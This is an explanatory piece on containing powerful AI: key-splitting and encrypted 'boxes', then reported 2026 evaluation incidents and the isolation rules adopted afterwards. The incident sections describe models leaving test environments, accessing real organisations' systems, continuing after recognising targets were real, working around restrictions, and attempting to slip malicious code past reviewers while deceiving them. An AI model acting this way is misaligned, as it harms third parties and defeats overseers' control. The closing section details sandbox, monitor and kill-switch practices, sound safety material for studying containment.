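Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from arrangements that slow the whole field. It says such arrangements need coordination between government and industry, and that it wants a lawful, verifiable mechanism as soon as possible. So even a company willing to slow down doesn't expect its own restraint to be enough.

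### Who would hold the key?

If a seal works, whoever controls it decides who benefits from the AI inside. With an encrypted box, the holder of the secret key would choose which answers to read and might be able to keep them from everyone else. The high cost would limit this control to the few governments and companies that could afford such a box. Some critics consider this concentration of power about as dangerous as a hostile AI.

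The keepers could split the key. Seven countries might each hold a piece, with any five pieces enough to decrypt an answer. Any three countries could then keep the box closed, but five could still conspire against the other two. Splitting the key controls only the decryption, so the countries would also have to agree at the start on the AI's code and on the checker.

Countries that didn't trust one another to run the computer could share the computation as well. Secure multi-party computation divides a calculation among several groups so that none of them can see all of it. Adding this to homomorphic encryption would multiply the cost by roughly another 100, from $1 billion to $100 billion.

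Another proposal uses multi-party computation instead of homomorphic encryption. Its proponent says this would be several orders of magnitude faster and would not depend on an unproved assumption about lattices. However, secrecy would then depend on the groups not pooling their pieces, so it would rely partly on a political agreement instead of mathematics.

Publishing every answer would make secret deals harder, but it would also expose the public to whatever the AI wrote. The risk would be acceptable for a one-bit verdict on a theorem but reckless for a long piece of advice.

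Encryption can concentrate power, but a company that keeps a powerful unsealed model to itself has the same advantage over everyone else and can use the model more freely. That risk is therefore a good reason to share control of a box, but a weak reason to prefer an unsealed AI that one company controls.

### Open connections in 2026

Developers have the most reason to keep an AI contained during safety tests, because they don't yet know what a new model can do and often switch off its usual safeguards to find out. In 2026, several of these tests reached real people and organisations.

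On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs.

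Those six runs all used an environment from an outside testing company, Irregular. The environment was supposed to have no internet access, and Claude's instructions said it had none. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company noticed until the review in July, although the earliest of these runs was in April. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs.

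There was no seal for Claude to break. The false statement in its instructions probably made things worse, because Claude assumed that most of the real systems it found were part of the simulation. The three models involved responded differently as evidence to the contrary built up. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued, Claude Mythos 5 suspected this but convinced itself otherwise, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, but they suggest that a wrong description of the boundary can be dangerous when the AI relies on it too.

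Anthropic's first search missed a set of records from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, with the same testing partner and the same kind of mistake. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. So for about six months, testers who believed their environment was sealed had, at least some of the time, been using an open one.

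The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access during a cybersecurity challenge. It did this partly so they could download tools and partly so the test would show what a capable attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models in July 2026. A boundary separated the models from the institute's other systems, and no model tried to break it.

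In 10 of the 122 runs, a model went outside its task and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the people reviewing it. A reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented harm.

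The high rate partly reflects the test. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. In others, it went beyond the task even though it had everything it needed. The institute had not told the model to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. In August the institute could not yet say when the model had realised its actions were real. On 23 October, AISI published a further investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

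AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Containment can lapse this way through habit, without anyone deciding to abandon it. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the discovery. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests.

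In October, Anthropic described milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), some from evaluations and some from its own everyday use of Claude. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions on what it could reach. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Claude was meant to stay within limits while connected to the internet, and the limits did not always hold. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. It still cut off internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

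Sceptics can fairly say that if specialists leave a connection open by mistake for months, people will not maintain a much more demanding seal for years. Supporters can answer that, of these incidents, only OpenAI's involved a model getting out of an environment that was actually isolated. Closing the connection would have prevented the others. Anthropic's later review gives this answer some support. In recent internal evaluations run inside its own sandbox, Anthropic found setup mistakes that models had used, but no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it was not supposed to reach. These models were working on set tasks, however, so the result is weak evidence about how a seal would hold against a model determined to get out.

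### Rules that require isolation

In its August account, Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices, and says it follows them too:

- Cybersecurity evaluations run without internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and testers confirm this before every evaluation.
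- Before the evaluation, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, preferably with a second sandbox around the first.
- Testers make sure the task can be solved, since a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.
- The instructions tell the model what it may and may not do. They say "you should not access the internet", for example, instead of claiming that it has no access.
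- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes beyond the task, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

The fourth practice addresses what went wrong at Irregular. If someone has left the connection open, an instruction not to use the internet still applies, but a false claim that there is no connection gives the model a reason to treat real systems as imaginary.

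The rules allow exceptions. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the outside tester have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its task. AISI has also decided that staff must justify internet access each time, and is building controls that would let a test reach only some parts of the network. Both organisations are trying to keep their tests realistic, and both will come under pressure to grant more exceptions if isolated tests start to miss what models can do. Anthropic can also relax its rules, because it wrote them itself.

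A company can make some of these choices harder to reverse by accident. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone permits it, so the boundary stays closed if engineers do nothing. It is also building controls to stop employees from unintentionally running agents with weaker protections.

Anthropic's testing rules do not apply to customers who use its generally released models, such as Claude Fable 5. Those models have filters that block prohibited cyber activity, and customers can connect them to the internet. Anthropic therefore requires this kind of isolation for testing a model with its safeguards off, but not for most users once the model is on sale.
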